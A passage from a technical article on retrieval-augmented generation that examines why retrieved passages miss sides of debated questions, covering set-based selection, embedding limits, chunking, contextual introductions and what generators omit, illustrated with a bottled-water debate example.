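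Chen and Choi also tried reranking the first 100 results with a penalty for passages that resembled those already chosen. Coverage improved in four of the eight combinations, with the largest gain for Contriever on the web snapshot, from 30.6% to 33.6%. But the share of passages containing any perspective fell in all eight. The best weight for dissimilarity in tuning was 5% or less in seven of the eight combinations. Dissimilarity is a poor guide to which side a passage takes, because opposed passages can have almost the same wording, and passages can also differ just by discussing separate matters.

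### Correcting the lean of an embedding model

Another approach is to train the embedding model to lean the opposite way. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* on 200 political questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer to choose from. They measured the retriever's bias as the share of questions where its top document was conservative minus the share where it was liberal. The embedding model GTE-base scored −0.43, a clear liberal lean, though this score includes any lean in the collection itself.

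They then trained versions of the model with different leans, connected them to six language models and measured the bias of the answers on the same scale. The results roughly followed a straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

Here R is the bias of the answers, E is the bias of the retriever, and L is the bias of the language model without any documents. The sensitivity s is how much the retriever's bias affects the answers, and ε stands for other effects of adding a document. The table shows five of the language models.

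| Language model | Bias without documents | Bias with GTE-base | Retriever bias that gives neutral answers on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

For Llama 405B, changing the retriever's bias from −0.43 to 0.04 moves the bias of the answers from −0.47 to 0, so the answers' bias changes by about as much as the retriever's. For Llama 8B, it changes by only about 0.6 times as much, so the retriever has to be more conservative to compensate. A neutral retriever would therefore not make the answers neutral, and a retriever tuned for one language model could introduce a new bias with another. Kim and colleagues offer no way to find the right setting without testing the whole system.

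The correction reduced general search quality only slightly. On a standard benchmark, the nDCG of the top result was 0.526 for the original model and between 0.481 and 0.526 for the corrected versions. But each language model received only one document per question, so it never had both sides in its context. With a retriever bias of 0.40, if every retrieved document took a side, 70% would be conservative and 30% liberal. The answers could then average out to neutral over 200 questions even though each was based on a document from one side.

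## Why do a few passages leave gaps, and does choosing them as a set help?

A retriever scores each passage separately, so its scores can't reflect whether the passages together cover both sides or every argument. In the ten-passage example, the second-ranked passage repeats the landfill argument. It is worth including if the first-ranked passage is absent but adds nothing if that passage is already in the context, so no fixed score can be right in both cases.

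Scoring documents one by one can waste considerable space. When Tu and colleagues used the evaluators' answer key to choose documents for the questions in TREC RAG 2024, five documents covered 86% of the nuggets, while a strong retriever that scored documents one by one covered 76% with ten.

### Coverage as a property of the whole set

For any set of passages S, let

f(S) = the number of distinct arguments that appear in at least one passage of S

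The gain from adding a passage p is the number of arguments in p that S lacks. This gain can shrink as the set grows, but it can't increase. If a set A is part of a larger set B, then

f(A ∪ {p}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {p}) − f(B)

because any argument that p adds to B is also missing from A. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

Checking every possible set to find the best one is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten passages from 100. The greedy rule is much faster. It starts with an empty set, adds the passage with the largest gain, recalculates the gains and repeats until the set is full.

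George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The proof is short. Suppose the best k passages cover M arguments and the greedy set so far covers f(S). Together, the best k passages must contain at least M − f(S) arguments that S lacks, so at least one of them would add (M − f(S))/k or more. The greedy rule adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps the gap is at most

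M × (1 − 1/k)ᵏ < M/e

For four passages, (3/4)⁴ is 0.32, which guarantees 68% of the best coverage.

The greedy rule can miss the best set when passages contain several arguments. Suppose one passage contains P1, P2, C1 and C2, another contains P1, P2 and P3, and a third contains C1, C2 and C3. If two passages can be chosen, the rule picks the four-argument passage first and ends with five arguments, while the other two passages together contain all six.

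In the ten-passage example, each passage contains at most one argument, so the greedy rule finds the best possible coverage. The table shows how the rule picks four passages, with ties going to the passage most similar to the question.

| Step | Ranks of passages that would add an argument | Passage chosen | Arguments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All except 3 | Rank 1 | P1 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Rank 4 | P1, P2 |
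| 3 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Rank 5 | P1, P2, C1 |
| 4 | 8, 9, 10 | Rank 8 | P1, P2, C1, C2 |

The greedy set covers four of the six arguments, two on each side. The plain top four cover only P1 and P2.

The even balance is partly luck, because f counts arguments regardless of which side they support. If the passage containing P3 had scored 0.67 instead of 0.61, it would have replaced C2 in the last place, leaving three arguments for the ban and one against.

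C3, the argument about families without safe tap water, is still missing. At the last step it would have added as much as C2 or P3, but it lost the tie because its wording is furthest from the question. A developer could give arguments different weights and keep the 63% guarantee. If C3 counted double, the greedy rule would choose it first. But someone would have to set the weights, and neither people nor language models judge the strength of arguments very consistently.

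### Why different wording is a poor substitute

The calculation above requires knowing which passage makes which argument. A real system has to estimate this, and the cheapest estimate is based on wording. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, repeatedly adds the passage p with the highest value of

λ × sim(p, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(p, s)

Here sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine, q is the question, and the maximum is over the passages s already chosen. With λ = 1, this is ordinary ranking by relevance. Lower values of λ penalise passages that resemble one already chosen.

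The trouble is that two passages can make the same argument in different words, or different arguments in similar words. Suppose the system has chosen the first-ranked passage, "Bottled water should be banned because the bottles fill up landfills". Two of the candidates for the next place are:

- "A ban on bottled water takes away a choice that adults should make for themselves" (C1), with a similarity of 0.74 to the question and, say, 0.85 to the chosen passage.
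- "Empty water bottles pile up faster than cities can clear them" (P1 again), with a similarity of 0.73 to the question and, say, 0.70 to the chosen passage.

With λ = 0.5, C1 scores 0.37 − 0.425 = −0.055 and the repeat scores 0.365 − 0.35 = 0.015, so MMR ranks the repeated argument above the first objection.

Dissimilarity probably works better for ambiguous queries than for debates, where nearly all the passages are about the same thing. Much early research on diverse search results addressed ambiguous queries. Samuel, Yates and colleagues give the example of "east ridge high school", a name shared by schools in many places. Pages about different schools contain different place names, so a difference in wording often indicates a difference in meaning.

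The evidence that MMR helps on questions with many nuggets is weak. In *Search for Coverage*, Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a dense retriever on three datasets, and the share of nuggets found in the first ten results changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. But they set λ to 0.99, which left the penalty almost no influence, so their test doesn't show what a larger penalty would do. Chen and Choi tried a similar penalty on debated questions, and it did not reliably help either.

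### Predicting what each passage adds

A more direct approach is to list what the answer needs and estimate which passages supply it. The system in *Covering the Unseen* (2026) has a language model write subqueries and then chooses five passages from 200 candidates. It uses a facility-location function, which in its basic form is

F(S) = the sum, over all subqueries, of the highest similarity between that subquery and any passage in S

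Like f, F has diminishing gains, so a passage on a neglected subquery adds much more to it than another passage on a well-covered one.

A controlled test kept the subqueries the same and changed only how the system chose passages. Choosing them as a set raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with ranking each passage by its average similarity to the subqueries. It took only 60 milliseconds longer. But these were factual questions with short answers, and two of the three datasets require combining facts from several documents. The test shows that scoring passages independently wastes places in the selection, but it didn't measure how many arguments in a debate a set would recover.

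Tu and colleagues designed their system for long answers. It works in four steps:

1. BM25 finds 100 candidate documents, and a dense retriever trained for coverage reorders them.
2. GPT-4o writes ten subquestions that together should cover the question.
3. A model that processes a document and a subquestion together estimates the chance that the document answers it. The results form a table, or coverage matrix, with a row for each document and a column for each subquestion.
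4. The system treats every value above 0.3 as an answered subquestion and applies the greedy rule until it has ten documents. The dense retriever's order breaks ties and fills any places left when no document would answer a new subquestion.

Here is how the last two steps might work for four passages from the bottled-water example, with invented estimates.

| Passage | What would a ban do to waste? | What would people drink instead? | Who lacks safe tap water? |
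|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (P1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rank 6 (P1 again) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rank 8 (C2) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rank 10 (C3) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The system now picks C3 first because it counts as answering two subquestions. A suitable subquestion can therefore bring in an argument worded very differently from the original question, if the passage containing it is among the candidates. The system picks P1 next because it answers the remaining subquestion. No other passage answers a further subquestion, so the system fills the third place by similarity, which selects the repeat of P1 and leaves out C2.

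C2 and C3 are different arguments, but both bear on what people would drink, and the system counts subquestions instead of arguments. A threshold of 0.5 would fix this example, because C3 would count for only one subquestion and all three arguments would fit. But in Tu and colleagues' tests, a stricter threshold gave worse results because it left too many generated subquestions with no document that counted as an answer.

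The next table shows how each part of the system affected the first ten documents on TREC RAG 2024. The last two rows use the answer key, so they indicate how much the results could improve with better subquestions or better estimates.

| Method | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall | Relevance nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever trained for relevance | 0.625 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| With extra training for coverage | 0.656 | 0.762 | 0.798 |
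| With predicted coverage and the greedy rule | 0.702 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
| With the real nuggets as subquestions | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| With the real links between nuggets and documents | 0.887 | 0.858 | 0.857 |

α-nDCG rose from 0.625 to 0.702, but subtopic recall rose by only 0.026. With about 14 nuggets per question, that recall gain is about one additional nugget for every three questions. Choosing the documents as a set accounts for 0.008 of the gain, or about one nugget for every nine questions. Most of the improvement in α-nDCG must therefore come from placing new information earlier in the list. That helps a person who stops reading after three results, but a generator receives all ten documents anyway.

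Even the gain in α-nDCG may be overstated, because Tu and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold on the same questions they used for the evaluation. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the full system scored 0.677 and 0.672, much closer to the 0.656 of the retriever alone. They did not test whether the score differences were statistically significant.

The last two rows suggest that most of the remaining loss comes from errors in estimating which document answers which subquestion. Perfect subquestions raised α-nDCG by only 0.016, while perfect links between documents and subquestions raised it by a further 0.169. Some of the 0.169 gain is artificial, because the evaluation used the same links, supplied by a language model, as the perfect selector. If the model wrongly decided that a document contained a nugget, the selector got credit for choosing that document.

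Even perfect selection did not reach full coverage. With the real links, five documents covered as many nuggets as ten did, so the other 14% were evidently missing from the 100 candidate documents.

### Can training build coverage into a single score?

Estimating a coverage matrix takes 1,000 predictions for 100 documents and ten subquestions. Ju and colleagues avoid this computation by training a dense retriever, CoveR, to give higher scores to documents that answer many subquestions. Once trained, it searches like any other dense retriever.

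The training questions came from Bing users. One was "Why are gas prices spiking?", with subquestions about taxes and about supply and demand. A language model rated how well candidate documents answered each subquestion, from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as an answer. The researchers then paired each question q with a document p⁺ that answered 50% to 75% of its subquestions and with several documents of low coverage. Training reduces the loss

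−log( exp(cos(q, p⁺)/t) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/t) )

where the sum covers p⁺ and the documents it competes with, and t is 0.02. Minimising this loss pushes the embedding of the question towards documents with broad coverage and away from the others. A smaller second term teaches the model to score a document for the whole question roughly as it would on average for the subquestions.

The table compares CoveR with other retrievers by the share of nuggets found in the first ten results. The retrievers in the first three rows use the same underlying model, which has 149 million parameters.

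| Retriever | NeuCLIR 2024 | CRUX-DUC04 | CRUX-MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for relevance | 55.4% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| Trained for relevance, with MMR | 55.4% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| CoveR | 66.9% | 62.7% | 59.0% |
| SPLADE-v3 (110 million parameters) | 73.7% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (8 billion parameters) | 69.5% | 66.4% | 60.9% |

CoveR had clearly better coverage than the version trained for relevance, but its relevance nDCG rose by about as much (12, 6 and 7 points on the three datasets). It may simply have found more relevant documents, with no less repetition among them. Qwen3 Embedding, a much larger general-purpose model, had better coverage than CoveR on all three datasets. So did SPLADE-v3 on NeuCLIR, although it is smaller than CoveR and wasn't trained specifically for coverage.

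CoveR also scores each document separately. It can rank a document that answers eight subquestions above one that answers two, but its score doesn't reflect whether higher-ranked documents already answer those eight. It suits long documents that discuss many aspects of a question. In the ten-passage example, nine passages contain exactly one argument each, so a preference for broad coverage would at best demote the remark "I agree, ban it", and the repeats of P1 would still rank highly.

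### Does a better set lead to a better answer?

Tu and colleagues found that even choosing documents with the answer key produced no fuller answers than choosing them with predicted coverage. They also tested a version that scored the documents one by one.

| How the documents were chosen | Nuggets in the context | Nuggets in the answer | Vital nuggets fully in the answer | Factual sentences that the cited sources support |
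|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, with the coverage-trained retriever | 79% | 24% | 35% | 72% |
| As a set, with predicted coverage | 80% | 27% | 35% | 71% |
| As a set, with the answer key | 89% | 25% | 32% | 64% |

The predicted set seemed to do slightly better than one-by-one scoring, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On CRUX-DUC04, however, answers based on the predicted set contained 2.4 percentage points fewer nuggets. Across both datasets combined, the difference was 0.3 points. On this evidence, choosing documents as a set did not produce more complete answers.

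Tu and colleagues suggest that documents with more distinct nuggets have less in common, so a short answer has to cover unrelated points instead of developing a few. Their experiments don't test this explanation. The small generator may matter too. Samuel, Martin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 50 documents, and found that fuller search results did tend to go with fuller answers.

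Having the generator rewrite its answer from the same documents worked better. The generator criticises its first answer, names the documents it underused, and writes a new answer of about 18 sentences instead of 12. One extra pass raised the share of vital nuggets fully included in the answer from 34% to 41%, and a second raised it to 42%, a total gain of 8.6 percentage points. A third pass brought no improvement. The share of factual sentences supported by their cited sources fell from 70% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance.

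The extra length alone does not explain the gain. When the researchers asked for 18 sentences in the first answer, it contained no more of the nuggets available in the context. When they gave the model the text of the nuggets it had missed, the answers contained 77% of the nuggets in the context. However, the model repeated the supplied text without being able to attribute it to a document, so the cited sources supported only 41% of the factual sentences. For a debated question, pointing the model to a neglected passage is therefore probably safer than giving it a ready-made argument.

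### Could one search return the right set?

A set-based method needs a pool of candidates to choose from, while a simpler system passes the top k passages straight to the generator. The simpler system works only if some query embedding ranks exactly the right passages first. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that, if embeddings contain too few numbers (dimensions), no such query embedding exists for some sets of passages.

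They consider n documents whose embeddings have length 1 and d dimensions. For every possible set of k documents, there must be a query embedding, also of length 1, that scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is the margin, which protects the ranking against small errors. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

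The proof has two parts:

- Query embeddings for different sets must be far apart. Take two sets S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query u for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query w for T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives (u − w) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the document embeddings. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so u and w must be at least 2γ apart.
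- There is limited room for points that far apart. Balls of radius γ around the query embeddings don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones.

With a margin of 0.1, the bound gives the following minimum numbers of dimensions.

| Documents in the collection | All sets of 2 | All sets of 10 |
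|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 |

The formula requires only about 40 dimensions for all sets of five from Chen and Choi's 906 million web passages, far fewer than the 1,024 in Yang and colleagues' embeddings.

Weller and colleagues give much larger figures for sets of 100 and 1,000, some in the thousands. But *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large collection, the gap between the scores can't exceed about 1/√k for sets of k documents, however many dimensions there are. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents, so no embedding could meet the requirement behind the larger figures.

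The bound is a minimum, and real systems may need more dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without any text or language model, representing every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is 4. Part of that difference is due to the training method. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a different loss function needed far fewer dimensions. They also proved that achieving the largest possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k), which grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

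### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, such as quokkas, and exactly two profiles are correct. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46. That group has 1,035 possible pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of them.

The task is trivial for a person, but the embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their first 100 results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. In a smaller version with only the 46 profiles, the best embedding model still put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the first two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all the profiles and queries at once, made no mistakes. BM25 depended on matching exact words. When the researchers replaced the items in the smaller version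 with synonyms, its score fell by 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

A lack of dimensions doesn't explain the failures on LIMIT. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank any k documents first, which means five for LIMIT, where k = 2. This result allows extremely small margins, so five dimensions would not work in practice. But Weller and colleagues themselves fitted the 46-profile version into 12 dimensions, and the models they tested have at least 1,024.

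Researchers disagree about how much training can help. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar profiles with other items, but the share of correct profiles in its first ten results reached only 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause of the low score. Archish S and colleagues split LIMIT itself into training and test data and raised the same measure from about 1% to about 40%, possibly because their models had already seen the relevant profiles during training. However, performance on ordinary web questions fell by more than 40%. Models that keep several embeddings per text reached 98% on LIMIT and lost only about 1% on the web questions.

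In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether poor retrieval comes from the document embeddings or the query embeddings. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, used the known correct documents to calculate a query embedding that would rank them first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal embeddings found at least 95% of the correct documents. The embeddings that trained models produced for the same queries rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%.

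Calculating the ideal embeddings requires already knowing the answers, so they can't be used in practice. But they show that search could usually be much better with the same document embeddings. Finding the right query embedding for a new question is harder. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 98% of the correct documents for its training questions but 25% for new ones.

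The bound therefore can't explain by itself why a search returns only one side of a debate. It proves that some sets can't be returned when there are too few dimensions, but it doesn't identify those sets. A debated question needs only one suitable set, and the proof doesn't show that sets with both sides are harder to return than sets with one. Song and colleagues' results suggest that the query also matters, since better queries found about twice as many perspectives in the same document embeddings.

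The bound also matters less to a system that retrieves 100 candidates and then chooses five as a set, because those five only need to be among the 100, not the top five for some query embedding. But a larger collection has more irrelevant passages that can take up those 100 places. When Archish S and colleagues added a million web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, the share of relevant abstracts in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%.

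## What is lost when texts are cut, shortened and summarised?

A system can find the right document and still lose its argument. It cuts the document into passages before the search, may embed only the beginning of a long passage, and may shorten the text again to fit the generator's context window. The generator then condenses what remains into a few sentences.

### A passage that seems to take the other side

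Suppose an essay in favour of banning bottled water contains these lines:

- "Some families still have lead pipes. Without bottled water, they would have nothing safe to drink."
- "That is the best objection, but it fails. The law can exempt any town whose taps are unsafe."

If the system cuts between the objection and the reply, the objection becomes an argument against a ban. A classifier that sorts passages by side will label it "against", and a generator that cites it may attribute to the author a view the author rejects. Someone who reads only the reply can't tell which objection fails. The reply also shares no word with "Should bottled water be banned?", so the search will probably find the objection and miss the reply.

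A common remedy is to let neighbouring passages overlap. If the second passage begins one sentence earlier, it contains both the objection and the reply. But the misleading first passage stays in the index and may still rank higher. The overlap also has to be long enough. A 20% overlap is about one sentence in a 100-word passage, while the 15% overlap in Agrawal and colleagues' 4,000-token passages is 600 tokens, or several paragraphs.

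*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) found no measurable benefit from overlap between passages. The test used factual questions with short answers, passages of 50 to 500 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter generator. Overlap changed the share of exactly correct answers by at most 0.1 percentage points, and an overlap of 20% increased the number of passages by a quarter. Cutting only between sentences worked better than cutting after a fixed number of tokens. However, a single sentence often contains the whole answer to a factual question, so the test provides little evidence about objections and replies.

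Longer natural units, such as paragraphs, may suit arguments better. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compares 36 ways of splitting texts from six fields. Pairs of paragraphs, each sharing one paragraph with the next pair, had the highest average nDCG (a measure of ranking quality), at 0.459, compared with 0.244 for pieces of 100 characters. For about 78% of questions on legal texts, where arguments often run over several paragraphs, the first five results included a paragraph pair that fully supported the reference answer.

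Natural boundaries explain only part of the gap between 0.459 and 0.244. A 100-character piece has fewer than 20 words, so five paragraph pairs contain far more text than five of these pieces. Bennani and Moslonka avoided this problem by filling the same number of tokens with each method.

### Text that the system never reads

Embedding models have an input limit, and the software usually discards whatever exceeds it. The limit is 512 tokens for traditional models of the BERT family and 8,192 for the newer ModernBERT. If a developer gives a 4,000-token passage to a model with a 512-token limit, the embedding reflects only the first 13%. An objection in the remaining 87% has no effect on the passage's retrieval score. Even within the limit, most models give more weight to text near the start.

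The system may cut the text again after the search. Tu and colleagues gave their generator only 250 words of each document, so that every method they compared supplied the same amount of text. Their nugget labels apply to whole documents, so their measures may count a nugget as available even if it comes after the 250th word. Part of the loss they attribute to the generator would then be caused by truncation.

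Tools that fetch web pages can also pass on only the beginning of a long page. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the software around a model may cut messages short without any notice, and that developers can mistake this for a limit of the model. To tell the two apart, a developer has to keep a record of the exact text the model received.

A limit on the total length of the context excludes entire passages. Bennani and Moslonka added passages in order of rank until they reached a set number of tokens. With 300-token passages, a limit of 500 tokens fits one complete passage, 2,500 fits eight and 10,000 fits 33. Answers were closest in meaning to the reference answers at about 500 tokens, while exact matches peaked at about 2,500. A 500-token limit would be a poor choice for a debated question, because one passage rarely contains both sides.

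### Giving a passage its surroundings back

A developer can add information about the rest of the document to each passage instead of making the passages longer. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, describes two ways to do this.

Late chunking reverses the usual order of splitting and embedding. The model first processes the whole document and produces an embedding for each token, which also reflects the surrounding text. The system then averages the embeddings h₁ to hₘ of the m tokens in a passage:

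passage embedding = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m

The other method, contextual retrieval, comes from the AI company Anthropic. A language model reads the document and writes an introduction of 50 to 100 tokens for each passage. For the misleading passage above, it might write: "This passage is from an essay in favour of a ban. The author describes an objection here and rejects it in the next paragraph."

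*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) compared these methods on eight tasks in which passages depend on the rest of the document. A typical passage is "He became emperor in 1804", which doesn't mention Napoleon. The table gives nDCG out of 100 for all eight tasks and for two of them, along with indexing time per document.

| Method | Average of eight tasks | Football articles | COVID-19 articles | Time |
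|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage embedded separately | 52.0 | 19.1 | 61.7 | 18 ms |
| Late chunking | 61.0 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 16 ms |
| Introductions by a language model | 72.4 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 1,891 ms |
| Late chunking with extra training | 75.6 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 15 ms |

The football result is an extreme case because the researchers had removed explicit mentions of each article's subject from every passage except the first. On the COVID-19 articles, adding context made retrieval worse. The questions often matched technical terms in a passage, and late chunking weakened those matches.

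Late chunking also changes only the embedding. A reranker or generator still receives the bare passage, so the essay's objection would still look like the author's own view. Hou and Chen (2026) measured in *ConTra* how much this matters for reranking. They had a small language model write introductions for the same eight tasks, and varied whether the search, the reranker or both used them. In the last two rows, the search is replaced with PPLX-4B, an embedding model that takes the surrounding text into account.

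| Search uses | Reranker reads | Relevant passages in the first 15 | Final nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | Passage only | 77% | 0.648 |
| Passage with introduction | Passage only | 85% | 0.692 |
| Passage only | Passage with introduction | 77% | 0.694 |
| Passage with introduction | Passage with introduction | 85% | 0.759 |
| PPLX-4B embeddings | Passage only | 94% | 0.731 |
| PPLX-4B embeddings | Passage with introduction | 94% | 0.814 |

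PPLX-4B found the most relevant passages, but the reranker used them poorly until its input included the introductions. A generator probably needs the introductions too if it has to report whose view a passage expresses.

Introductions can be inaccurate or too long. When Hou and Chen trained models to write them without a reward for factual accuracy, errors appeared in 16.0% of 200 introductions checked by hand, compared with 4.5% for the full method. A false introduction can also mislead the generator if the system passes it on as part of the source. When Hou and Chen removed the penalty for long introductions, the average length for their largest model grew from 18 to 239 tokens and nDCG fell from 0.847 to 0.708. Passages from the same document then began with much the same background, which made them hard to tell apart.

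Introductions written by the untrained model slightly lowered nDCG on mostly self-contained passages, from 0.721 to 0.703. None of these tests measured whether an introduction correctly identifies the author's side, which is necessary for the essay on bottled water.

A third option is to search small passages but give the generator the whole section around each match. This would restore the reply to the objection but use more of the context. Shaukat and colleagues included a version of this in their comparison, but they treated the small passages as the unit of retrieval, so their results don't show what the larger section adds to an answer.

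### What the generator leaves out

*PerSphere* separates what the search finds from what a language model can state. Its dataset has five to six perspectives per question on average and is in two parts. Each perspective has one supporting document in the first part (185 questions) and can have several in the second (878 questions).

The researchers took the first 20 documents from their best retriever, GritLM, and had GPT-4-Turbo summarise each relevant document in one sentence. They then checked which expected perspectives these sentences expressed. In a separate test, Claude 3 Sonnet summarised all the documents for a question together, and GPT-4-Turbo scored the summary from 1 to 10.

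| Measure | One document per perspective | Several documents per perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Perspectives in the first 20 documents | 97% | 77% |
| Perspectives in the one-sentence summaries | 77% | 60% |
| Score of the full summary, first 20 documents | 8.05 | 6.25 |
| Score of the full summary, exactly the right documents | 8.80 | 7.28 |

The one-sentence summaries left out about a fifth of the perspectives the search had found. The model processed one document at a time, so a crowded context can't explain the loss. Some of it may be measurement error, since GPT-4-Turbo's decisions about matching sentences agreed with those of two people in 83% and 86% of cases.

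When Claude summarised single documents known to support a perspective, its sentence expressed that perspective 80% of the time in the first part but only 61% in the second. Yet both parts lost about the same share of the perspectives found. Repetition in the second part is a likely reason, because a perspective supported by several documents has several chances to appear in a summary. Repeated arguments waste places in a short list, but they can make the generator less likely to miss the point.

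Adding documents did not reliably improve the full summaries. In the second part of the dataset, going from 10 to 20 documents raised Claude's score from 6.16 to 6.25 but lowered GPT-4-Turbo's from 6.20 to 6.04. With 100 documents, the paper reports scores of 4.43 for Claude and 6.06 for Llama 3.1 70B, but doesn't say which part of the dataset they are for. If they are for the second part, Llama scored higher with 100 documents than with 20 (5.11), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that a smaller set works better.

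Summarising in stages worked better than summarising everything at once. Four copies of a model each summarised some of the 20 documents, and another copy merged the summaries, combining similar perspectives. This raised Llama 70B's score on the second part from 5.11 to 5.89. The scores GPT-4-Turbo gave correlated at 0.70 with human scores but tended to be higher, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

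These models all date from 2024, but the problem hasn't disappeared. Tu and colleagues' small generator also left out most of the nuggets in its context.

### Does the order of the passages still matter?

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models used information at the beginning or end of the context better than information in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle. This result, known as "lost in the middle", led many developers to put the best passages at the beginning and end of the context.

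The effect is much smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They tried this document in five positions and calculated the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with 500 questions per language.

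| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because the gap between the best and worst of five results can't be negative. Accuracy varied even less when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

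Real search results differ from this test because the other documents are usually on the same topic and can mislead the model. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues in which a passage's position had only a marginal effect in practical RAG systems. A favourable position gives more influence to misleading passages as well as useful ones, so the two effects tend to cancel out.

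These tests require a model to find one fact. A summary of a debate has to include many points, and order may matter more for that task. In *PerSphere*, putting the documents in reverse or random order generally lowered the scores, but the paper tested only 2024 models. When the list leans to one side, the order can also determine which side comes first in the generator's input. Testing whether current models can find a fact in the middle doesn't measure whether they still give that side more space.

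### Length and conflicting passages

A longer context might hurt because it contains more text or because more of its text competes with the relevant passage. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the two. A language model gives every token in the context a share of its attention, and these shares add up to 1. If s is the score of the relevant text and sⱼ the score of each other item, the relevant text receives

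share = eˢ / (eˢ + the sum of e^sⱼ over all other items)

Suppose the relevant text has an attention weight eˢ of 100 before normalisation, and each neutral token adds 0.001. Then 32,000 neutral tokens add only 32, and the relevant text has 100/132, or 76%, of the attention. Adding one rival statement that also has a weight of 100 reduces that share to 100/232, or 43%.

Liu tested five small models on questions about statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text. With neutral text, one model answered at least 96% of questions correctly even at 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same format replaced the neutral text, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly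 when there was no such conflict, and 25% to 52% when there was at least one.

The fall in accuracy is less alarming than it sounds, because nothing in the text indicated which of two codes for the river was correct, and a person would also have had to guess. The experiment is better evidence that neutral text does little harm and that the models tend to follow the statement that gets more attention. The share of attention on the original statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' performance, while length explained at most 8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so attention may reflect the models' choice rather than cause it.

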